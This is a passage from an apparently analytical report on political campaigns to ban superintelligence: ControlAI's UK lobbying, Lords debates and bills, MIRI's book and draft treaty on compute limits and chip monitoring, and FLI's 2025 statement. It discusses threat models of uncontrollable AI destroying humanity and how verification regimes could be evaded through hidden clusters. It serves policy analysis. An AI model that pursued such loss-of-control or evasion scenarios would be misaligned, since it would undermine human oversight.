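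The evaluators also rate ControlAI's request to politicians as "high", the same grade they give Zero Hour. Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill, while ControlAI's back a promise of regulation that leaves the details open. That promise is closer to the motions that the evaluators dismiss elsewhere as adding a name to a list.

Recruitment is an early stage of a campaign. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another of the comparisons, led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI had not yet changed a law. Such a comparison also cannot show how many politicians would have become concerned without a briefing. García Martínez gave some of the credit to deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress.

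### Two debates in the House of Lords

Some signatories went well beyond the statement. In December 2025, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, compared the danger of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons and called for international cooperation to prevent a race. Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, asked for a ban. Two short debates in January 2026 show roughly how common support for a ban was.

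Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for help with his speech. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Goldsmith wanted a prohibition "unless and until we know how it can be controlled".

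Nine of the speakers that day appear on ControlAI's list, but only these two asked for a ban in their own words. A third, Baroness Cass, agreed with nearly everything Fairfax had said. Among the others, Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, wanted an agreed definition of AGI and better global standards. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, talked mainly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and cited a £240 million defence contract with the software company Palantir. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked for binding legislation, better training and attention to AI's energy use. All of them could consistently sign the same call for binding regulation.

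The second debate, on 29 January, was about a moratorium itself. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium. He argued that countries had agreed to limit nuclear and chemical weapons in times at least as turbulent as the present. Hansard (2026) records ten speakers before the minister's reply, who were about evenly divided.

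Two Liberal Democrats supported Hunt, as did the Bishop of Hereford and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The bishop called an international moratorium "the only safe way forward". Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, concluded after talking to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Patel, also a crossbencher, agreed that it would not work. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but unachievable while Donald Trump was president.

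Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, worried that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first. He thought it would be much easier to build in secret than a nuclear weapon. But the largest training runs of the time were not much easier to hide, because they needed enormous data centres. Hunt had in any case asked for an international agreement, which would bind other countries as well as Britain.

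Labour peers spoke on both sides, and so did Conservatives across the two debates. Peers disagreed about enforcement, rivals and timing, and hardly mentioned party. Neither debate ended in a vote, so no party had to decide how its members should vote.

Because ControlAI helped with the speeches, the debates are weaker evidence that lawmakers were spontaneously concerned. PauseAI, a separate campaign, did similar work. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI in December thanked two PauseAI members for helping to prepare it (Hansard, 2025).

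### What ministers answered

The government's position hardly changed during these months. When the campaign passed 100 supporters, the technology department replied that "AI is already regulated in the UK", California Insider reported. On 8 January Lord Leong, answering for the government, told peers that most AI should be regulated where people use it, for example by the health or financial regulator. Clement-Jones asked whether that left developers of general AI unregulated. Leong said the government was still deciding at what level to regulate, and that a single AI bill covering everything would be very difficult.

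Hunt raised superintelligence again at question time on 26 January. The minister replied that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In the moratorium debate three days later, Baroness Lloyd of Effra pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and to a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under control. She declined to speculate about legislation. On 3 February Leong told Baroness Berger, a Labour signatory, that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on national security (Hansard, 2026). Ministers accepted much of the campaign's warning in these exchanges but did not promise regulation.

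One reason may be that ministers heard far more from AI companies than from ControlAI. Using official records, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They cautioned that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and that ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, though backbenchers do not write government bills.

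### A shutdown power, then a bill to ban superintelligence

On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

The amendment, printed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed regulations giving a minister power to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems in it, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important networks had been compromised, that an AI system had helped cause this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption of critical infrastructure. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Data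 centres would have to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, and operators could challenge enforcement action in the High Court.

The amendment would not stop a company from developing superintelligence. Its shutdown power applies only after something has gone badly wrong, when, by the campaign's own account of the danger, a shutdown might not work. ControlAI wrote in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the amendment could provide the first legal definition of superintelligence. But the term appears only in a list of subjects that ministers would have to report on every six months, so even if this counts as a definition, it would not restrict anything.

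The Commons debated the amendment alongside many others on 16 June but did not add it to the bill. The government had enough votes that day to defeat any proposal it opposed. MPs rejected another proposal, for a strategy on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. ITPro reported that Clement-Jones then proposed similar shutdown powers in the Lords.

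By this time ControlAI was openly asking for more. García Martínez had written in February that once parliamentarians understood the problem, the advisers could move on to discussing a prohibition. ControlAI had published its plan for a ban before it briefed most of the parliamentarians, which counts against calling this a bait and switch. In July Sobel argued for a ban himself in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House.

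On 8 September 2026 he introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Out-Law News reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that ControlAI had drafted the bill, and that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, asking him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others.

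This letter, which asked for a specific law, is a far better measure of support for a ban than the statement. Ninety-three members at Westminster had signed the statement by May, so some of them did not sign the letter. At least one of the letter's signatories, the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin, was not on the May list. The 70 or so who signed the letter came from several parties and made up about one in 20 of all MPs and peers.

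The government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Burnham also acknowledged such risks when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned him in the Commons that month, as reported in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The party's leadership was opposing a bill from one of its own MPs, so the dispute was between ministers and backbenchers rather than between parties.

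### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has used the same approach abroad, with fewer results so far. lgonza and the co-author reported that a single employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence followed, and ControlAI began a campaign there, calling for a prohibition from the start. In the United States, the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. ControlAI had also begun work in Germany, but the evaluators gave no figures for it.

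These are counts of meetings, which do not commit politicians to anything. The American numbers are also small for a Congress of 535 voting members, where each office has far more staff than a British MP and technology companies employ hundreds of lobbyists. Britain remained the only one of the four countries where ControlAI had a long public list of lawmakers from rival parties.

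## MIRI's draft treaty and the book that carried it

ControlAI approached lawmakers one at a time and asked them to sign a fairly mild statement. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead presented the most alarming version of the argument to the general public in a book. It then published a complete draft of an international agreement that would stop anyone from training more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

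MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky began his career trying to build AGI. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he changed course when he realised how hard such a system could be to control. He then spent two decades on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals fit human interests. By 2022 he had lost hope of solving it in time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls Yudkowsky's post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

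### The argument of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. It starts from the fact that developers train modern AI instead of writing its behaviour by hand, so nobody can read in a model's weights what the system will try to do. Training an AI to complete long, difficult tasks makes it better at pursuing goals, but doesn't let anyone choose those goals precisely. A superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival might kill everyone deliberately, to prevent people from building a rival, or as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". On this view it makes no difference whether an American or a Chinese company builds it first, so only a worldwide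 halt would help.

MIRI's policy researchers argue that a 10% chance of extinction, a figure many experts consider plausible, would be enough to justify a halt. They also point out that a halt would delay mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and dangerous concentrations of power. People who do not worry about rogue machines could support it for those reasons, which matters because the proposal needs support from both parties.

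### Two versions of the treaty

MIRI published two treaty texts. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the book's website, and its drafters warn that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised and much fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a defence of the whole plan. Both texts set the same limits on training but would distribute power quite differently.

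| | Draft published with the book | November 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governing body | A new international agency with a 15-seat council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | A council of the United States and China, which other countries may join later |
| How the council decides | By majority vote on most matters | By consensus, so either country can block a decision |
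| Medium-sized training runs | Can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can take longer | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Restricted AI research | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, and all work on AI beyond machine learning | Work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the rules harder to verify |
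| Monitoring of researchers | May cover their jobs and whereabouts | May cover their jobs |

The November text reflects who builds advanced AI, and its research ban is narrower than the first draft's. But because it requires consensus, China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Under the first draft, a majority of the council could order a surprise inspection of a suspected secret data centre.

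### How the November agreement would limit training

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses an odd definition of superintelligence, an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that, the agreement treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would measure the computing power used to develop a system and would not have to judge how intelligent it is.

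Under the draft treaty, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Many existing models took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train and have weights that anyone can download. Governments cannot recall those models, but they would forbid anyone to use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

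These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. ControlAI's plan required a licence above 10^25 FLOP, so MIRI would ban training runs a tenth the size of the smallest ones ControlAI wanted to license. MIRI's treaty would end the training of new frontier models on the day it took effect, although people could keep using existing ones. Mowshowitz's argument that a superintelligence ban might stop almost nothing at first therefore does not apply to it.

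Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities rather than the computing power used to train them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the computing limit low to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms.

The paper gives an example of how this would affect three developers. It calculates that 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The other times scale in proportion.

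| Training run | Size | Chips and time | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, at a university | 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 16 H100s for just under 4 days | No report or approval, and the chips can stay in the lab |
| Medium, at a start-up | 10^23 FLOP | 256 H100s for about 4½ days | Legal with approval, in a registered data centre |
| Frontier, at a large AI company | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | About 5,800 H100s for 100 days | Illegal |

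The start-up would have to submit all its code, its training data and an estimate of the computing power it needed. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and agree in writing. The start-up could use only techniques from an approved list. During training, officials could examine partly trained versions of the model and order a pause if they saw something worrying. The start-up could not legally spend 2 × 10^23 FLOP on improving an existing open model, although it could seek approval to train a new model with the same amount of computation.

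The frontier run is the same size as the one used earlier to illustrate ControlAI's licensing system, under which the company could apply for a licence. Under MIRI's agreement, the run would be 50 times over the limit, and officials could make exceptions only for uses they considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology. The company could not avoid the limit by using a few unregistered chips either, because 16 H100s would take a century to complete the run.

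### Finding the chips and watching what they do

The treaty depends on governments knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to register anything. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Officials would treat a broken chip as a working one until they had certified its destruction.

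New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories produced all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could follow every chip from the factory to a registered site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

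Inspectors would then need to tell whether a data centre was running an old model, which is legal, or training a new one. Scher explained that one way is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Groups that train a large model together constantly exchange updates, while chips that answer users' questions exchange little data, so the restricted data centre can still answer questions but becomes very inefficient at training. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, or repeat part of the work a data centre had reported and compare the results. If none of these methods gave them enough confidence, the chips would have to be switched off.

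### Limits on research and action against outsiders

The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips, since these advances would weaken the limits on computing power. Officials would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery or climate modelling.

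To check on this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and auditors from both countries could work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff. Governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Countries that stayed out would be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions. If there was credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The same would apply to a member that cheated. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each attack afterwards,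 but since it would decide by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against itself.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment as it left. The agreement would last until scientists had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with other dangers such as misuse.

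### How people received the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drew praise from an unusual mix of people. Its website quotes several former security officials, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security; and Jon Wolfsthal and R.P. Eddy, who both worked at the National Security Council. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, also recommended the book, and the actors Stephen Fry and Mark Ruffalo and the musician Grimes praised it.

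Several of them were far from agreeing with the book. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. Spaulding told readers they did not have to accept its predictions or prescriptions. The comedian Patton Oswalt wrote that it was too late to stop AI, nearly the opposite of the book's message. Of the former officials, Wolfsthal agreed with the book most. He found the case for near-certain annihilation compelling and called for governments to act together.

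The endorsements are weaker evidence about the parties. Wolfsthal had worked for Obama and Eddy for Bill Clinton, while Spaulding had served in administrations of both parties. No serving politician is on the list. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* reports that many people in Congress and the executive branch declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. MIRI had an interest in believing the private praise, but even by its account, the politicians thought speaking up was risky.

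Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, did speak up. He held up the book at a congressional hearing, recommended it, and told his colleagues that AI companies were not really focused on the problem it raised. Sherman had been warning about "engineered intelligence" for years, so the book mostly supported a view he already held.

Reviewers on the left disagreed about the book. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, according to Wikipedia's article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The New Yorker put it on its list of the year's best books. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), the Guardian's David Shariatmadari wrote that anyone who cared about the future should read the book's arguments. He also noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but added that a serial doom-monger can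 still be right.

Reviews in specialist and centrist publications mostly addressed whether the book's argument worked. Kraus, in the legal and security site Lawfare, thought the argument depended on three unsettled questions. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argued that all that mattered was whether the central claim was correct. Transformer's review said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read; Transformer covers AI policy. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but much less coherent. None of these complaints is particularly left-wing or right-wing.

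On the American right, the clearest reactions were to the wider campaign against superintelligence. CBS News reported that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, hosts of popular conservative programmes, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement. Their signatures show that they were open to the cause, but not that they agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about extinction. David Sacks, a former White House official, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his remark in April, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Both Sacks and OpenAI had their own reasons to dislike the movement.

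Far fewer people read the treaty than the book. The endorsers had seen advance copies of the book months before the November agreement came out, and reviewers of the book had little reason to discuss details such as how many chips a university may own. Readers who liked the book's warning also did not always like its remedy. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the first two parts the best available introduction to the risk for a general audience, but judged the last part pretty bad and the recommendations poor. The book's reception is therefore good evidence that respectable people would discuss extinction in public, but it does little to show that they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

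### Could anyone verify it?

Scher and colleagues spend much of their paper answering objections. Scher also acknowledged weak points in the August talk, saying that verifying a ban on research looked "pretty hard" and that it was unclear whether inspectors could find smaller data centres. In the paper, he and his colleagues estimate that chips that can reliably report their own use, even when a government is trying to cheat, are two to five years away.

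The authors reply that large projects are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a fair-sized town. Intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Finding the rest would take sales records, whistleblowers and domestic police.

This is convincing for the largest sites but less so for smaller ones. The paper concedes that it is unclear whether anyone could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. By its figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 12 days. The resulting model would resemble those people were already using safely in 2025, so one such violation would not be a disaster unless better algorithms made runs of that size dangerous. The agreement therefore depends heavily on its research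 ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

### Would it ban ordinary research?

The authors say they dislike restricting research and would avoid it if they could. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. Without such restrictions, inspectors would have to lower the size of the clusters they monitor at the same rate to keep the same level of safety. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would soon be inspecting home computers, which the authors consider impractical and wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

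If those trends continue, it is hard to fault the argument that a limit on computing power would not last without a limit on research. But a great many AI researchers mainly work on making models better or cheaper to train. The authors hope the ban would hardly affect other fields, but admit it might have to be fairly broad within AI. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too wide, since it might include spellcheckers.

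### Is it a threat to civil liberties?

Someone worried about state power could object to almost every part of the plan, from the register of chips to the interviews with scientists. The ban on teaching and publishing would be especially hard to defend in the United States. The closest American precedent is the rule that some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The paper acknowledges that courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional.

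Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the current path is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence it can control, between one and ten people might end up with more power than anyone has ever had. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear plants, controls exports and carries out extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and that narrow rules and transparency could reduce the danger of abuse.

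The point about concentrated power should appeal to people who distrust large technology companies, including many Republicans and Democrats. The precedents are less helpful, because comparing the new system to existing government surveillance is unlikely to reassure libertarians who already object to that surveillance.

### Does it rely too much on China?

MIRI admits that its draft treaty would require the United States to give up its lead in AI. The treaty would also let Chinese officials veto medium-sized training runs on American soil. American officials would have the same power in China, but the Chinese veto would probably still be very easy to attack in a Republican primary, especially while Donald Trump is criticizing global control of AI.

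Scher and colleagues argue that no American policy can work without China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, someone else would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. Under their proposal, each government would receive all the inspectors' information and check it through its own intelligence operation, so neither would have to trust the other. Abecassis has compared the proposed coalition to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

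That comparison works only once both governments see the threat. Scher said in his talk that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy the country that built it, so a government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. A government that doubted it would still have a strong reason to cheat. According to the paper, neither government was worried enough by mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

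### "There is not yet political will"

The paper says this in its abstract and conclusion. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, answers that many policies lack political will "right up until" they suddenly have it, and suggests that a crisis, a surge of public support or better-informed policymakers could create it. Some policies do gain support this way, but that is no reason to expect that this one will.

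The November paper also outlines a slower route. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on each other's power grids and hospitals, and would start tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. A politician from either party could support the early steps without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

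MIRI is ambivalent about a gradual approach. The draft on the book's website advises against starting with smaller steps because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand", and the November paper presents its stages as one possible path, not a recommendation. The paper also warns that delay would make the agreement harder to enforce. Once an AI can do much of the work of improving AI, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as the training of new ones, and the paper offers no settled method for that.

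## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, a few weeks before MIRI published its full agreement. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". The first signers included people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

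### What the sentence asks for

The signers disagreed on what to call their demand. Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, two signers who had held off on earlier appeals to pause AI described it as a pause. The institute called it a ban in a newsletter titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

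The prohibition would end only if both conditions held, so neither scientific consensus nor public support would be enough alone. The sentence does not define who counts as a scientist (whether someone employed by an AI company does, for example), how broad a consensus has to be, or whether "public" means one country's voters or people worldwide. Scientists would also have to agree, before anyone had finished the system, that development *will* be safe. Most of the later dispute was about the requirement for scientific consensus.

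A reader of Mowshowitz's post on TheZvi objected that no technology, from fire and the printing press to mobile phones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. The historical point is mostly fair, but the prohibition covers only superintelligence, so less capable AI systems would not have to meet either condition.

The sentence does not define superintelligence. The usual definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, appears only in the Future of Life Institute's preamble. The institute's launch announcement used a looser definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and TIME reported that the organisers meant a system better than people at all useful tasks. An AI that beat everybody at two-thirds of cognitive tasks would be superintelligent under the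 announcement's definition but not under the preamble's.

The statement also doesn't specify an enforcer, a start date or a limit on computing power. ControlAI and MIRI had each chosen a number of operations above which the law would apply, and both had to defend their choice. The institute avoided that criticism because it didn't propose a limit. One signer, commenting on TheZvi's post, wanted the prohibition to cover AGI too, because anyone who had a true AGI could turn it into a superintelligence by adding hardware or running many copies. Another reader replied that there probably wasn't enough consensus for that yet.

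### How the institute gathered its signers

The Future of Life Institute wrote the statement and circulated it before the launch (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*). The institute's list of open letters dates the statement 22 September, exactly a month before its public release, so the institute may have spent about that long collecting signatures. Organisers told TIME that they wanted a new campaign focused on superintelligence because they thought it could arrive in as little as one to two years. They kept the text minimal to attract a wide range of people.

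The organizers also sought particular kinds of people. The Associated Press report *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) described the inclusion of Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement. Max Tegmark said in his debate with Dean Ball that he had spent a lot of time talking to many of the first signers. The list therefore shows whom the institute could persuade and is not a representative sample of prominent conservatives or liberals. Bannon and Beck could easily have refused, so their signatures are still informative.

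Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, told TIME that people already held these beliefs but did not feel free to state them. The preamble describes the same aim as creating "common knowledge", which exists when people know that others share their view and know that the others know it too. A commentator who privately opposes a race to superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking like a crank, and a long list of respectable names reduces that fear. Tegmark also wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. He invited the heads of AI companies to sign but did not expect them to.

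### Signers by camp and by office

The table sorts some of the best-known names, with the public offices they had held.

| Camp | Signers | Public office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative media | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck | Bannon is a former White House strategist |
| Democratic politics | Susan Rice, Joe Crowley | A former national security adviser and a former congressman |
| Military and security | Mike Mullen, Jon Wolfsthal | A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Bush and Obama, and a former National Security Council official |
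| Religion | Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim, Paolo Benanti | None in elected politics; Moore has advised Trump, and Benanti advises the Pope on AI |
| Science | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Daron Acemoğlu | None |
| Business | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson | None |
| Entertainment and royalty | Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Stephen Fry, will.i.am, Prince Harry and Meghan | None |
| Politics outside the US | Mary Robinson, several British and European parliamentarians | A former president of Ireland, and sitting legislators |

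The institute counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories at the launch and eight in its newsletter. A few people in the AI industry also signed, including Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, and the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, according to *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had also signed.

Nearly all the American politicians on the list had left office. The institute's newsletter mentioned seven former members of Congress from both parties, but no current ones. Mowshowitz included a remark by Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, under comments from signers, but it is unclear whether Beyer signed. His remark urged policymakers to consider a danger raised by "these leading thinkers", which sounds like praise from an outsider, and did not mention signing. One reader of the post doubted that an unnamed "he"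 had signed, and may have meant Beyer. Tegmark mentioned Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator, while recalling why the first signers had signed, but the institute's announcements do not list Sanders either.

No sitting Republican or Democratic member of Congress is therefore confirmed as a signer. A little-known legislator could be among the tens of thousands of names, but an organisation that publicised seven former members would surely have publicised a serving one. The British and European parliamentarians were in office, though O'Brien did not give their names or parties.

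ControlAI's list in Britain was almost the reverse, with 93 sitting members of Parliament, few of them household names, signing a milder text. Bannon and Beck could tell millions of conservative voters that opposing superintelligence was compatible with being on the right, but they could not vote for a bill or lose an election over it. Republicans wondering where their party stood got a strong cue from these prominent commentators and the opposite cue from the party's leaders in the White House.

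The most interesting signer on the right may be Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cited his signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right, and contrasted that concern with the views of Trump officials Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, who had recently dismissed such fears.

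### The reasons they gave

In his debate with Ball, hosted by Shapira, Tegmark said the early signers had different reasons for signing. Mullen and other security officials worried about loss of control, because to them a machine overthrowing the US government would be about as bad as a foreign power doing so. People "from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders" worried that superintelligence would make workers economically useless and dependent on handouts. Tegmark said conservatives regard such payments from the state as socialism, while Sanders and others on the left dislike the idea of a few technology companies making them. Faith leaders thought superintelligence an affront to human dignity, and some objected to jokes in San Francisco about building a god.

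As an organiser, Tegmark had good reason to make the coalition sound coherent, but the signers' own words mostly support his summary. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch announcement under a later date, quoted 11 signers besides the institute's own leaders. Only two, Russell and the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, mentioned extinction. At least five, including Moore, Kim and Fry, talked about control. Moore called superintelligence "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and said it was unnecessary because AI tools could cure diseases without it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also thought it unnecessary, and Robinson feared that it would undermine "the very foundations of our common humanity".

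Kim, another evangelical leader, was more cautious than Moore. He warned against racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves open going ahead with them. Wolfsthal wanted developers to show that the technology could not escape human control, but he was writing about AGI, which the statement does not cover.

Gordon-Levitt's comment had the least to do with the statement's text. He wanted AI for medicine and national security but objected to systems that "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising. He said this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. His complaints were about products already on sale in 2025, which a prohibition on superintelligence would not remove.

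*Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, by two signers, says that a good future requires both avoiding catastrophe from superintelligence and reversing global warming, a reason for signing that few people on the American right would share. Nate Soares of MIRI would have worded the statement differently but did not want to quarrel over small differences. The wording let people sign for almost any of these reasons, which helped the coalition grow but makes it hard to predict which laws its members would support.

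### Coverage on the right and the left

Conservative outlets did not treat the statement as a left-wing project. Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organisation founded by Charlie Kirk, ran a short, neutral news report. It explained the demand, named Bannon and Beck alongside Rice and the Sussexes, and listed the concerns in the preamble. It repeated the results of the institute's accompanying poll without criticism and quoted no opponent of the ban, even though Trump's advisers disliked the idea.

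Fox also covered the statement. The institute's newsletter reproduced two remarks that it presented as part of that coverage, including a warning that the technology "could fly off the handle". The institute picked remarks it liked, so they are weak evidence of Fox's coverage as a whole, but they suggest that some of it was sympathetic.

The left-leaning Daily Beast led with human extinction and the "godfathers" of AI, as journalists often call Hinton and Bengio. The report from Turning Point, a conservative group, was calmer and gave more space to the politicians and commentators. Neither presented the ban as one party's cause.

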